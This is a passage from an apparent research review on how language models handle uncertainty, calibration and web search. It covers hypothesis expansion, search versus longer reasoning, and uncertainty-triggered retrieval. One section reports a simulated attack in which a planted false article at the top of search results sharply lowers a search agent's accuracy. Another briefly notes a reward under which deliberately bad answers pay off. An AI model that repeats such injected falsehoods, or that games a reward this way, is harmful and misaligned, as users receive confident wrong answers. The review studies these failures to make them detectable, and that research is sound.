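A model can also learn to choose "none of the above" more often without becoming much better at judging when it is right. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with this option, using pairs of right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The average of the two rose from 46.3% to 56.2%, so the training did more than make the model choose the option more often. However, a test containing only questions with the right option removed would have shown a gain about three times as large.

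Rejecting a list of wrong options should be easier than noticing that an open-ended trace has left out the right answer. A list, unlike an open-ended question, gives the model a few specific claims to check, and it can reject each of them without knowing the answer. None of these studies tests this directly, but Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) provide some indirect support in *From Small to Large*, which gave fourteen models medical questions with and without the options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Correcting for lucky guesses would remove only about 6 points of that gap, though some exam questions also make little sense without their options. Models therefore often recognise a right answer that they would not have produced themselves.

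In one way, the removal test is harder than an open question, because a model that knows the right answer could simply write it if it had no list to choose from. The models that Bedi and colleagues tested got 81% to 96% of the original questions right, so many of their failures were probably on questions they could have answered. The failure rate in a removal test is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model overlooks a missing hypothesis in ordinary use.

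*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) introduces a benchmark of medical multiple-choice questions and describes conformal prediction as a generally robust way to identify overconfident answers. But a cut-off set on questions that include the correct option would not carry over to questions that lack it.

### Surprise and structural evidence

In a removal test, the model has to judge the remaining options from what it already knows. In other situations, new observations keep arriving and can show that every current hypothesis is wrong. For example, a doctor might see one test result after another that no disease on the list would explain.

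*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small artificial world. Sixteen numbered positions each have label 0 or 1, and every observation has an 8% chance of showing the wrong label. The learner starts with threshold rules, under which all positions from some boundary upwards have label 1 and the rest have label 0. In a quarter of the games, the true rule is an interval. Only a block of positions has label 1, and the positions above it go back to 0, which no threshold can represent. In the other games, the true rule is a plain threshold, a threshold with one or two exceptions, or a threshold that moves once.

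The surprise of a single label is −ln q, where q is the probability the learner gave to that label. A label with a probability of 8% has a surprise of 2.5 nats, and such labels turn up by chance even when the learner's hypotheses are right.

Structural evidence compares the current hypotheses with a catch-all predictor, which assumes no rule at all. It only keeps a smoothed count of the labels seen at each position:

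structural evidence = ln(probability of all labels under the catch-all) − ln(probability under the best current hypothesis)

Suppose ten positions have each appeared once with the label that a threshold predicts, and an eleventh then appears with the wrong label. If the catch-all starts with a count of one for each label, it gave each of the ten expected labels a probability of only 50%, while the threshold gave each 92%. The structural evidence is therefore about −4.3, even with the wrong label included. If the eleventh position keeps appearing with the same wrong label, and no other threshold fits better, the evidence becomes positive at its third appearance and reaches 4.7 at its fifth.

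If the current family of hypotheses contains the truth, the chance that the evidence ever reaches ln(1/α) is at most α. For α = 5%, this threshold is ln 20, or about 3.0, which the example passes at the fifth sighting. If the truth lies outside the family, the evidence grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations.

This catch-all can reveal a misfit because it makes predictions. The "Everything Else" option that Noorani and colleagues use in conformal prediction makes none, so no observation about the question can support it. Structural evidence also requires repeated observations, and a user who asks one factual question usually gives the model nothing to compare with its predictions.

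### Whether a wider search is worth its price

Strong evidence of a misfit doesn't settle what to do about it. In this world the learner can carry on, pay a small price to record an exception at one position, or pay more to expand, which means switching to a predictor that also considers intervals. It can also wait for one more label before choosing. Li and colleagues approximate the value of expanding now, compared with never doing so, as

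H × [pΔ − (1 − p)δ] − price

Here H is the number of rounds left and p is the probability that the learner needs the richer family. Δ is the loss per round from not expanding when it is needed, and δ is the loss per round from expanding when it isn't. Suppose p is 0.7, Δ is 0.3, δ is 0.05, and expanding carries a one-time penalty of 4. Expanding is then worth 5.85 − 4 = 1.85 with 30 rounds left, but 1.95 − 4 = −2.05 with ten rounds left, even though the evidence is the same.

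A rule that expands whenever the evidence reaches a fixed level can't take into account where the next observation will be or how large the penalty for expanding is. Both matter in one of the paper's cases, where a threshold at position 4 fits every observation except two labels at position 15, and position 16 hasn't been observed. An interval has a probability of 71% and an isolated exception 21%. With a penalty of 4 and 30 rounds left, it is best to expand at once if the next observation will be at position 2, where all the explanations agree, but to wait for the next label if it will be at position 16, where they disagree. With a penalty of 16, it is best just to record an exception.

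### Predictions that move and decisions that don't

Li and colleagues described this game in words to thirteen language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 families. The models had to choose an action without reasoning first. In a second version of the same prompt, the final question was instead which label the model expected at a position that had not come up.

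When expanding was the best action, the models' predictions had moved towards the interval rule 53% to 65% of the time. But ten of the thirteen models almost never chose to expand. The other three often did, whether or not their predictions had moved.

The models responded to the failures mostly as if the threshold had moved, which is an explanation within the original family. Moving the threshold upwards would change the predicted labels at the top positions, so the shift in predictions doesn't show that the models had considered an interval. The models also changed their predictions well below the top of the interval, where a learner using the interval rule would have left them unchanged.

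Listing the failures in the prompt, with the positions where they recurred, hardly affected the decisions. A full description of the four kinds of game, including intervals, made most models more likely to expand, but by about the same amount whether the truth was a threshold or an interval. For Qwen3-8B, which Li and colleagues added to this test, the probability of expanding rose from about 2% to 71% even in games with a plain threshold. An abstention option might similarly make a model more willing to reject a list without making it better at recognising which lists to reject.

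The researchers then told the models how much expanding would gain per round. The models became more likely to expand as the gain rose, but eleven of the thirteen almost entirely ignored the price and the number of rounds left. With longer reasoning, Qwen3-8B and two OLMo 3 Think models weighed the stated gain against the price and the remaining rounds in nearly the right proportions.

Reasoning helped much less when the models had to estimate the gain from the observations. Only Qwen3-8B finished its reasoning in that condition, after a median of about 14,000 tokens. It put a probability of 7.9% on expanding when the truth was an interval, and 3.5% in matched games where the truth was a threshold. Expanding was the best action in 53% of the interval games.

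The traces suggest this happened because the right hypothesis seldom came up in the model's reasoning, even though the prompt offered a predictor that accounted for every kind of rule the game could produce. The words "interval" and "block" appeared in fewer than 1% of the traces, although a word count is a crude test. The model mostly treated the odd labels as exceptions to a single boundary. Models with 32 billion parameters made better use of a stated gain but, without reasoning, were no better at distinguishing interval games from threshold games.

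Small networks can learn to make this decision. Those that Li and colleagues trained in this world lost only 0.04 to 0.09 nats per game compared with a near-optimal policy, while a rule based on structural evidence lost 0.42, even with its threshold tuned to each price. But these networks only had to choose between ready-made predictors, and the richer one already contained the missing hypothesis. Answering an open question also requires someone to think of that hypothesis.

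### A learner that runs out of hypotheses

*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026) kept the list of hypotheses outside the language model. The learner is an ordinary program that works out the meanings of invented words. It receives scenes of one to four triangles or circles, which are red or blue and fast or still, along with a speaker's description of each scene in the invented language. For each word, the program starts with 32 possible meanings, such as "red" or "red and fast", and deletes every meaning that doesn't match how the speaker uses the word.

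Two of the words had meanings that were not on the list. One meant that a scene had more objects than the previous scene. The other meant that a scene had an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles. In all 30 runs, the program left both words untranslated.

In another version, the program called a language model when a word's list became empty. The language model read the record of observations and proposed up to five new rules in a restricted formal language. The program threw out any rule that contradicted the record, then tested the rest on four new scenes, writing down each prediction before the speaker answered. It found the right meaning in 18% of cases when Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed the rules and in 72% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Only about 11% of Haiku's valid rules fitted the record, compared with 67% of Sonnet's, but no wrong translation survived the tests.

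The success rates depend heavily on the setup. Sonnet's rate on the first word went from 30% to 0% and then to about 90% as Cordella and Cappelli changed the prompt and the code that parsed its replies. In one version, a sentence about abstaining made the model propose fewer rules.

An empty list is a far clearer signal than anything in Li's game, where the language model had to notice the misfit, estimate the gain from expanding and act on it. But a language model answering an ordinary question has no explicit list that could become empty. The signal also requires reliable observations, because a single mistake by the speaker can remove the true meaning from the list. Cordella and Cappelli tested this with six ordinary words whose meanings were on the list and a 10% chance of error per word. On average, the program translated 1.2 words correctly, left 4.7 untranslated and got 0.1 wrong.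 It still rarely made a false claim, but it was much less useful than without the errors.

A wrong meaning can also keep the list from emptying if it fits everything the learner has seen. Cordella and Cappelli tested this by showing only scenes where "red and fast" and "red triangle" were both true or both false. A learner that relied on those scenes chose the wrong meaning in all 50 runs. The full program could request scenes where only one of the two meanings was true, and it rejected the wrong one every time. When no such scene existed, it either reported both meanings or declined to choose. In this test the right meaning was on the list, so the program could use it to decide which scenes to request. Without it, the program would have had much less to guide that choice.

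## Search compared with longer reasoning

Document search can supply a correct answer that more samples or longer reasoning traces are unlikely to produce. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) compared search with longer reasoning on the same task and reported a far larger gain from search.

### Predicting how confident the experts were

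The task uses reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors end many sentences with a label such as "(high confidence)". The label reflects the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 labelled sentences and set aside 300 for testing. They removed the labels and asked each model to choose low, medium, high or very high.

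Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the experts' level for 48.7% of the statements without search and 89.3% with web search. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 45.0% to 88.3%. Random choice would score 25%, and three college-educated people without climate expertise scored 36.2%. A small classifier scored 53.7%, higher than the best model without search, although it had only learned wording patterns from thousands of the other labelled statements.

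To test longer reasoning, the researchers varied Flash's thinking budget, the number of tokens it may use for reasoning, from 0 to 24,576. Accuracy was 41.7% with no thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. At the peak, Flash got only ten more statements right than with no thinking, and this was the best result from many budgets tried on the same 300 statements, so the gain may be luck. Each figure has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the exact shape of the curve is also uncertain. Still, a large budget clearly did not improve accuracy the way search did.

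Confidence rose with the thinking budget, at least at first. When the researchers converted the four levels to a scale from 0 to 3, Flash's average was 6% above the experts' average with no thinking and 21.3% above it at 384 tokens. They call this overconfidence, but the labels express confidence in the climate statements, not in the model's own answers. A model that labels a statement "very high" may be quite unsure that the experts chose that label, and the task doesn't measure that uncertainty. A model can also come close to the experts' average while mislabeling many statements. Llama 3 8B's average was within 0.001 of the experts', yet it chose the wrong level for 59% of the statements. Flash's increase is therefore only loosely comparable with the rising confidence in wrong answers that Mei and colleagues found.

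Lacombe and colleagues repeated the reasoning test on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has sorted into five groups, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic". Flash's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% when they introduced reasoning, and was 62.2% at the maximum budget. Its average level rose from 15.6% to 35.6% above the experts' as the budget grew to 320 tokens. The groups don't form a simple scale of confidence, because "not classifiable" means the evidence is inconclusive, while "probably not carcinogenic" is a claim about the substance or exposure. They report no search results for this set, so their comparison of search with reasoning depends only on the climate statements.

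### Whether search simply found the label

The IPCC's reports are public, and each test statement appears in them with its label attached. A search for the statement's own words could return the full sentence, and the model would only have to copy the last two or three words. Suppose search finds the label for a fraction f of the statements and the model does as well as before on the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Pro,

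f + (1 − f) × 0.487 = 0.893

which gives f = 0.79. Finding the label for 79% of the statements would explain the whole gain, without any weighing of evidence. Flash's figures also give 79%. That would make sense if both models used the same search engine and found the same sentences, although two similar models could also benefit equally from real evidence.

An accuracy of nearly nine in ten is suspiciously high, because the line between medium and high confidence is a matter of judgement. A careful reader of the underlying studies would probably agree with the IPCC less often.

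Lacombe and colleagues instead conclude from the gain that the models lacked access to the right evidence more than the ability to reason about it. In their limitations section, they discuss whether the models may have seen the reports during training, and they suggest testing on unpublished research. They don't discuss whether search returned the labelled sentence. A log of the pages the models opened would do much to settle the question.

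A leak-free version of the test would block the reports and any summary or news article that repeats their labels. It would use statements the model could not have memorised and ask the model how sure it was of its own choice. Blocking sources is easier in a fixed collection than on the live web. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) describes one fixed collection, BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 hard questions and 100,195 documents, with the relevant evidence marked and checked by people. Researchers could remove a marked document and see whether the model still answers correctly and how confident it is.

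### Forecasting events that had not happened yet

Questions about the future avoid much of the leakage, because no page can contain the answer until the event happens. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) used 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events such as elections and economic figures. All the events were settled after the developers' latest stated training cutoff for any of the ten models tested. Each model forecast every event at five points in the life of the market, with and without search. The search tool returned only results from before the forecast date, and the models did not see the market's prices.

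The researchers scored the forecasts against those prices:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score)

A skill of zero means the model did as well as the market. Search raised the overall skill of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59, so it can improve a model's probabilities even when there is no answer to copy. But no model beat the market overall. The best, Claude Opus 4.5 with search, had a skill of −0.068.

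Search lowered skill in six of the 50 combinations of model and time. On average, it raised skill a great deal on economic figures (+0.96) and sports (+0.39), and lowered it slightly on politics (−0.08) and on science and technology (−0.03). On politics, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search (−0.005) but fell to −0.484 with it. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and each subject has only 30 questions, so a few surprising events could account for some of these differences.

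Dividing by the market's error also exaggerates the changes late in a market's life, when the price is usually close to the truth. If search cuts a model's Brier score from 0.15 to 0.10, its skill rises by 0.25 when the market scores 0.20, but by 1.0 when the market scores 0.05. A date filter can also let in later information, since a page can keep its old date after someone updates it.

These are yes-or-no questions, so the model knows both possible answers from the start. The results show that search can supply evidence for choosing between them, but they can't show whether search supplies an option the model had missed.

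### Stated confidence after a search

OpenAI's BrowseComp, published in 2025, consists of questions with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese counterpart, *BrowseComp-ZH*, with 289 questions. They concluded that search increases calibration error, which they say agrees with the results on the original BrowseComp. For example, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error was 59% when it answered from memory and 65% with search.

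R1's calibration error seems to have risen with search because its accuracy fell more than its confidence did. Its accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives about 82% without search and 73% with it. The comparison is also imperfect because the version with search was DeepSeek's consumer product, which searched only once per question.

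The other results from Zhou and colleagues also count against a general rule. The 15 models without browsing had an average calibration error of 67%, compared with 49% for the nine search products. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches repeatedly, had the highest accuracy (42.9%) and the lowest calibration error (9%). But ByteDance's Doubao had a higher calibration error in its deep search mode than in its standard mode (61% against 37%), even though its deep search answers were more accurate. These products differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of search. Some of the errors could also be inflated because, under the grading instructions, a response that gives no confidence is recorded as 100% confident.

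*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) reports a more controlled comparison with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model answered from memory, then with a tool it had only been told how to use, and then with the same tool after reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs code for maths. The table shows the model's accuracy and its average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

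| Questions and tool | Accuracy: memory | Accuracy: tool | Accuracy: tool and training | Confidence when wrong: memory | Confidence when wrong: tool | Confidence when wrong: tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
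| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |

Search made the model more confident in answers that stayed wrong, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because code often fails with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The model may then become more confident simply because it has searched. This is plausible, but the model used search for factual questions and code for maths, so the difference might come from the subject rather than the tool.

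Like Mei's study of longer reasoning, this comparison includes only questions the model still got wrong, so it leaves out the ones that search corrected. The trained search model had a calibration error of 0.528 over all of Natural Questions. If the model was about as confident overall from memory as it was on the selected errors, its calibration error without search was about 0.88 − 0.155, or 0.72. Search probably improved calibration on the whole set while making the remaining errors harder to spot.

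Training can reduce this overconfidence, but a poorly chosen reward can also lower accuracy. When Xuan and colleagues used the same reward as Guo and colleagues, calibration error on Natural Questions fell to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, answering as well as it can and stating 10% confidence earns an average reward of only 0.01, while a deliberately bad answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. The reward therefore gives the model little incentive to try when it is unlikely to be right.

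Their own reward adds a fixed bonus for being right. If q is the stated confidence, the model earns:

- right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

If both weights are 1, stating 10% confidence now gets an average reward of 0.11, which leaves a clear incentive to find the answer. With this reward, accuracy was 45.5% and the AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699, but the model was still markedly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.303. On another set of questions, with live web search, the training raised this model's AUROC from 0.659 to 0.823 but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 0.825 to 0.765.

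The evidence for larger models is weaker. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports experiments dated August 2026 in which models answered 783 factual questions with and without their built-in web search. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, and its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 86.8%, and its calibration error from 0.08 to 0.21. Kale attributes the worse calibration to systematic overconfidence, but a model that is wrong 9.3% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 0.093 on average. To reach 0.17, GPT-5 would also have to be far too unsure of many right answers. Another table in the paper lists 418 wrong answers for GPT-5 without search, while its reported accuracy implies only about 192. The gain in accuracy is believable because all four models tested show it, but these figures can't establish how search affected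 calibration.

Overconfidence seems common among agents, which are models that take a series of actions such as searches. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that stated confidence exceeded the success rate for all three methods it compared, although the scores were useful for ranking. One suggested reason is that agents tend to justify actions they have already chosen. *DualStake* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly measured an agent's confidence only after its final answer. Recording confidence after every search would show which document raised it.

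### What agreement measures when samples share a document

Supplying a document also changes what the other uncertainty scores measure. When every repeated sample starts from the same document, the samples show how much the model's answers vary given that document, rather than given the question alone. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, but gives B 98% of the time once it is given a page that supports B. Agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.98 whether the page is right or wrong.

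The uncertainty that disappears is the uncertainty about which document the model happened to read:

total entropy = average entropy with the document fixed + information the document gives about the answer

If a search is equally likely to return either of two pages, and one page always leads the model to one answer and the other page to another, the entropy of the answers is 0 with the page fixed and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in total. Ten samples from one page would all agree. Running a new search for each sample takes more resources and would reveal the disagreement only if the searches return different pages. If the same misleading article always comes first, the samples will still agree.

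Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured how several uncertainty scores change when a document is added to the prompt. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) They drew ten samples per question from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both old and small models, on three sets of factual questions. On PopQA, every score they tested fell on average when they added a document, even a deliberately irrelevant one. For Mistral, a score that roughly counts the distinct meanings among the samples fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with either the right document or an irrelevant one.

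The model may have replied every time that the irrelevant document didn't contain the answer. Ten such replies agree perfectly, but their agreement isn't evidence for any answer.

Soudani and colleagues set out five rules for how a good uncertainty score should respond to a document. The table shows the rules as tested, with Llama 2's average semantic entropy on PopQA. Their version of semantic entropy doesn't rescale the probabilities, so it can exceed 2.30, the usual maximum for ten samples, and can be above zero even when all the samples agree.

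| Effect of the document on the answer | What the score should do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer stays the same | Fall | 3.79 | 3.16 |
| Wrong answer stays the same | Rise | 4.10 | 3.38 |
| Wrong answer becomes right | Fall | 5.09 | 3.01 |
| Right answer becomes wrong | Rise | 4.19 | 3.41 |
| Answer stays the same, irrelevant document | Stay about the same | 3.90 | 4.32 |

The uncertainty score fell in all four cases with a retrieved document, including the two in which it should have risen. When a retrieved document turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model looked more certain than before.

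The test for wrong answers that stay the same is looser than the rule behind it. The rule applies only when the document contradicts the answer, but the researchers counted every unchanged wrong answer, whatever the document contained. A fall in uncertainty is less of a failure if the document was irrelevant or supported the wrong answer.

The scores still contain some information after retrieval. Wrong answers averaged about 3.4 and right ones 3.0 to 3.2, so a developer who always supplies documents could still use the scores to rank answers, though not well (AUROC 0.64). Using the same threshold with and without retrieval is riskier. All four averages were above 3.7 before retrieval and below 3.5 after it, so a threshold between those values would flag most answers produced without documents and pass most produced with them.

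To correct the scores, Soudani and colleagues multiply each one by a factor that depends on the document:

factor = 1.20 − 0.05 × (old and new answers match) − 0.05 × (document supports old answer) − 0.90 × (document supports new answer)

Each term in brackets runs from 0 to 1. If the document fully supports an answer that the model also gave without the document, the correction multiplies the answer's uncertainty by 0.2. If the model replaces an answer that the document supports with one that the document doesn't support, the factor is 1.15. When a separate fact-checking model judged support, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions. Nearly all the weight is on whether the document supports the new answer, which sampling alone doesn't check.

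The correction assumes that the document is accurate, as the researchers state. If a false page leads the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, the factor is 1.20 − 0.90, or 0.30. The correction then reduces the answer's uncertainty by 70% when it should have increased it.

### Documents that are sufficient but false

A single false page can make a model's answers much worse. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles about people, companies and events that don't exist, so that models could not answer from memory. They also removed any question that GPT-5 got right without tools in at least two of four attempts. Some of the invented websites were unreliable, but the true facts appeared in several independent articles. In half of the runs, the researchers added an article with detailed, plausible false claims at the top of the first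 search results.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when a false article was added, even though it could still find every true article and had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. Shah and Ozgur report that the agents seldom searched more when sources conflicted, and stayed highly confident when they were wrong. The researchers ran each question ten times in each condition. All ten runs of a question with the false article began with that same article, so many of the wrong answers probably matched, which would make them self-consistent errors caused by a document.

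The experiment simulates an attack, so it shows what can happen, not how often it does. It also used GPT-5, a model from 2025, and later models may compare sources more carefully. But the experiment separates whether a document contains enough information to answer the question from whether that information is true, which a developer might easily confuse.

*Sufficient Context* (2024) includes a prompt for checking the first of these properties. A model receives a question and some documents, and judges whether the answer can be inferred from them. This should catch the irrelevant pages that made Mistral's samples agree, but not a false article, since a false article can still answer the question completely.

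Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, set a stricter standard. Before answering, a model should state a confidence that matches its chance of answering correctly from the evidence it has, and it should update that confidence whenever new evidence changes the chance. A model that becomes more confident with every page it reads would not meet this standard. Their training method adjusts the confidence already present in the model's token probabilities to match how often the model answers correctly with each set of evidence. They report that the trained confidence depends on which evidence is present as well as how much. In principle, such training could also teach a model to distrust certain kinds of source, but only if the training examples include misleading documents.

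Search can supply a missing answer, but it doesn't ensure that the model can judge whether the answer is right. Suppose a model has almost no chance of answering a set of questions from memory. Search finds a page with the right answer for 70% of them and a misleading page for the rest, and the model repeats whatever it reads with 95% confidence. Its accuracy rises to 70%, but its confidence is 25 percentage points too high. That confidence is also the same for both kinds of page, so it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

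## Using uncertainty to decide when and what to search

Searching for every question takes time, and a misleading document can lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Many systems therefore search only when the model seems unsure. When the model is confident but wrong, these systems may never retrieve the document that would have corrected it.

### How an uncertainty trigger works

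The model first drafts an answer from memory, and the system calculates an uncertainty score for the draft. If the score is below a threshold, the user gets the draft. Otherwise the system writes a search query, adds the documents it finds to the prompt and has the model answer again.

*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) uses one of the simplest scores, the average negative log-probability of the draft's tokens:

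u = −(1/T) Σ ln P(token t)

Here T is the number of tokens. If a four-token draft has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.25. That score would trigger a search at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.3. In the paper's tests, a higher threshold let more questions skip the search, but the answers written without a search were less accurate on average.

Some earlier systems were more elaborate. FLARE (2023) checks token probabilities as the model writes and searches when one falls too low. Rowen (2024) compares answers in English and Chinese, or from different models, and searches if they conflict.

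### Accuracy and the number of searches

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such systems with 27 general uncertainty scores, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six question sets. The table gives the share of responses that contained the reference answer, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

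| Question set | Never search | Always search once | Best uncertainty score | Best of the eight systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% (0.81) | 49.6% (0.98) |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% (0.96) | 29.8% (2.14) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% (0.28) | 66.6% (2.06) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% (0.98) | 45.6% (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% (0.99) | 43.8% (3.45) |
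| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% (0.99) | 14.0% (3.63) |

The uncertainty scores saved many searches only on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On the other four sets, the best score triggered a search for at least 96% of questions. Three of those four require facts from several documents, and systems that searched repeatedly did better on them. On Natural Questions, FLARE and Rowen did not improve accuracy enough to justify their extra computation. FLARE averaged 2.07 searches per question and scored 45.0%, hardly better than never searching. Rowen scored 49.4% but used about seven searches and at least 30 model calls per question.

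A trigger should also beat searching on the same number of randomly chosen questions. On TriviaQA, searching on a random 28% of questions would give about 62.9% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for the best score, so the scores do pick out questions where a search helps. But the gap is only about 16 questions out of 500, and choosing the best of 27 scores for each set somewhat inflates it.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, tested this more carefully. They let Qwen3 models read zero, one or five passages per question and compared a confidence trigger with the best fixed number or random mixture of numbers under the same limit on average passages per question. With a limit of half a passage, the trigger was better in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. With a limit of one or more, it was substantially better only in some of the settings where the passages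 came from a large Wikipedia index.

A trigger can improve on always searching only by skipping searches that would do harm. A search can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one. When there is no limit on searches, a perfect trigger beats the better of always searching and never searching by the smaller of those two rates. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, searching with five passages from a small pool collected for each question corrected 33.7% of all answers and spoiled 3.7%, so a perfect trigger could add only 3.7 points to always searching. With Wikipedia, the rates were 14.7% and 13.2%, and the actual trigger gained 5.1 points with a limit of two passages.

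Even then, the draft answer takes time. In that Wikipedia test, writing the draft took 107 milliseconds, while retrieving one passage and answering from it took 132. The trigger is faster than always reading one passage only if it skips the search for more than about 81% of questions.

Confidence was also a poor guide to how many passages to read. Among the questions where a first passage changed whether the answer was correct, low confidence separated the answers it corrected from those it made wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58, close to chance. One difficulty is that the score mixes missing knowledge with ordinary randomness, and documents can supply only the knowledge, as *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out for token entropy.

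### When the model hardly ever asks for documents

A trigger based on stated confidence can fail because the model is overconfident. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) used a rule under which the model searched up to three times unless it stated at least 70% confidence. From memory, Mistral Small 4 answered 39.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly. With the rule, it searched only about seven times per 100 questions and reached 42.1%. When it read all three batches of documents for every question, it got 83.0% right. The batches included passages marked as supporting the right answer, so a real search engine would probably help less, but the trigger missed most of the questions that needed documents.

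Chhikara then calibrated the stated confidence using other questions that the model had answered without documents. Mistral now averaged 2.44 searches. It answered only 55.7% of the questions and got 83.1% of those right, so it correctly answered 46.3% of all questions. On MuSiQue, that share fell from 15.9% to 3.3% because the model withheld nearly every answer. Part of the problem is that the calibration kept lowering the model's confidence after the documents had made its answers more accurate. After three batches, the calibrated confidence had a larger calibration error than the original for all three models tested.

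On average across the three models, each new batch of documents turned 17.7% of answers from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong. Chhikara points out that a system needs to predict which questions will benefit from more documents, whereas a confidence score only estimates whether the current answer is right. A doubtful answer may stay doubtful because no useful document exists.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) deals with this with a second threshold. One model judges another's answers, and it declines to give a verdict if it is still too uncertain after reading documents. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, documents raised uncertainty on 14% to 29% of items, often because they were only partly relevant or conflicted. This seems a sensible use of the score, but it can catch a wrong verdict only if the judge is still uncertain about it.

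### One hundred questions, eight silent errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, 8 of them with the same wrong answer in every sample. Of the 80 right answers, 72 are unanimous and 8 vary. If the system searches whenever the samples disagree, it runs a search on 20 questions, of which the model got 12 wrong and 8 right. It never runs a search on the 8 unanimous errors, and no disagreement threshold can include them without also including the 72 unanimous right answers.

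Suppose also that a search corrects 75% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. These rates are close to the 73% and 7% that Dong and colleagues' figures imply for TriviaQA with small pools of passages. Suppose a quarter of the questions in each group are high-stakes, and a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10 units on those and 1 unit on the rest.

| Policy | Searches | Unanimous errors searched | Right answers | Cost of remaining errors |
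|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 0 | 80.0 | 65 |
| Search on disagreement | 20 | 0 | 88.6 | 37 |
| Search on disagreement, plus a random quarter of unanimous answers | 40 | 2 | 89.2 | 35 |
| Search on disagreement, plus all high-stakes unanimous answers | 40 | 2 | 89.2 | 31 |
| Always search | 100 | 8 | 91.0 | 29 |

Searching on disagreement achieves most of the gain in accuracy with 20 searches instead of 100, so it will look very good on a benchmark that reports only accuracy and search counts. The other 80 searches add only 2.4 right answers. If all errors were equally serious, many developers would reasonably stop at 20.

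If some errors do much more harm than others, it makes sense to search when the stakes are high as well as when the model is uncertain. In the example, this removes three-quarters of the remaining avoidable harm with a quarter of the remaining searches. It doesn't depend on the model detecting its mistake, but someone has to decide in advance which questions are high-stakes.

Searching on a random sample of questions with unanimous answers prevents less harm than searching on high-stakes ones, but it lets a developer measure how often unanimous answers are wrong. Two errors in 20 searches would be weak evidence about the true rate, while 200 in 2,000 would give a fairly precise estimate. The developer could then see which subjects produce the most silent errors and have the model always search on those. Searching only on high-stakes questions wouldn't give an unbiased estimate of the error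 rate on other questions.

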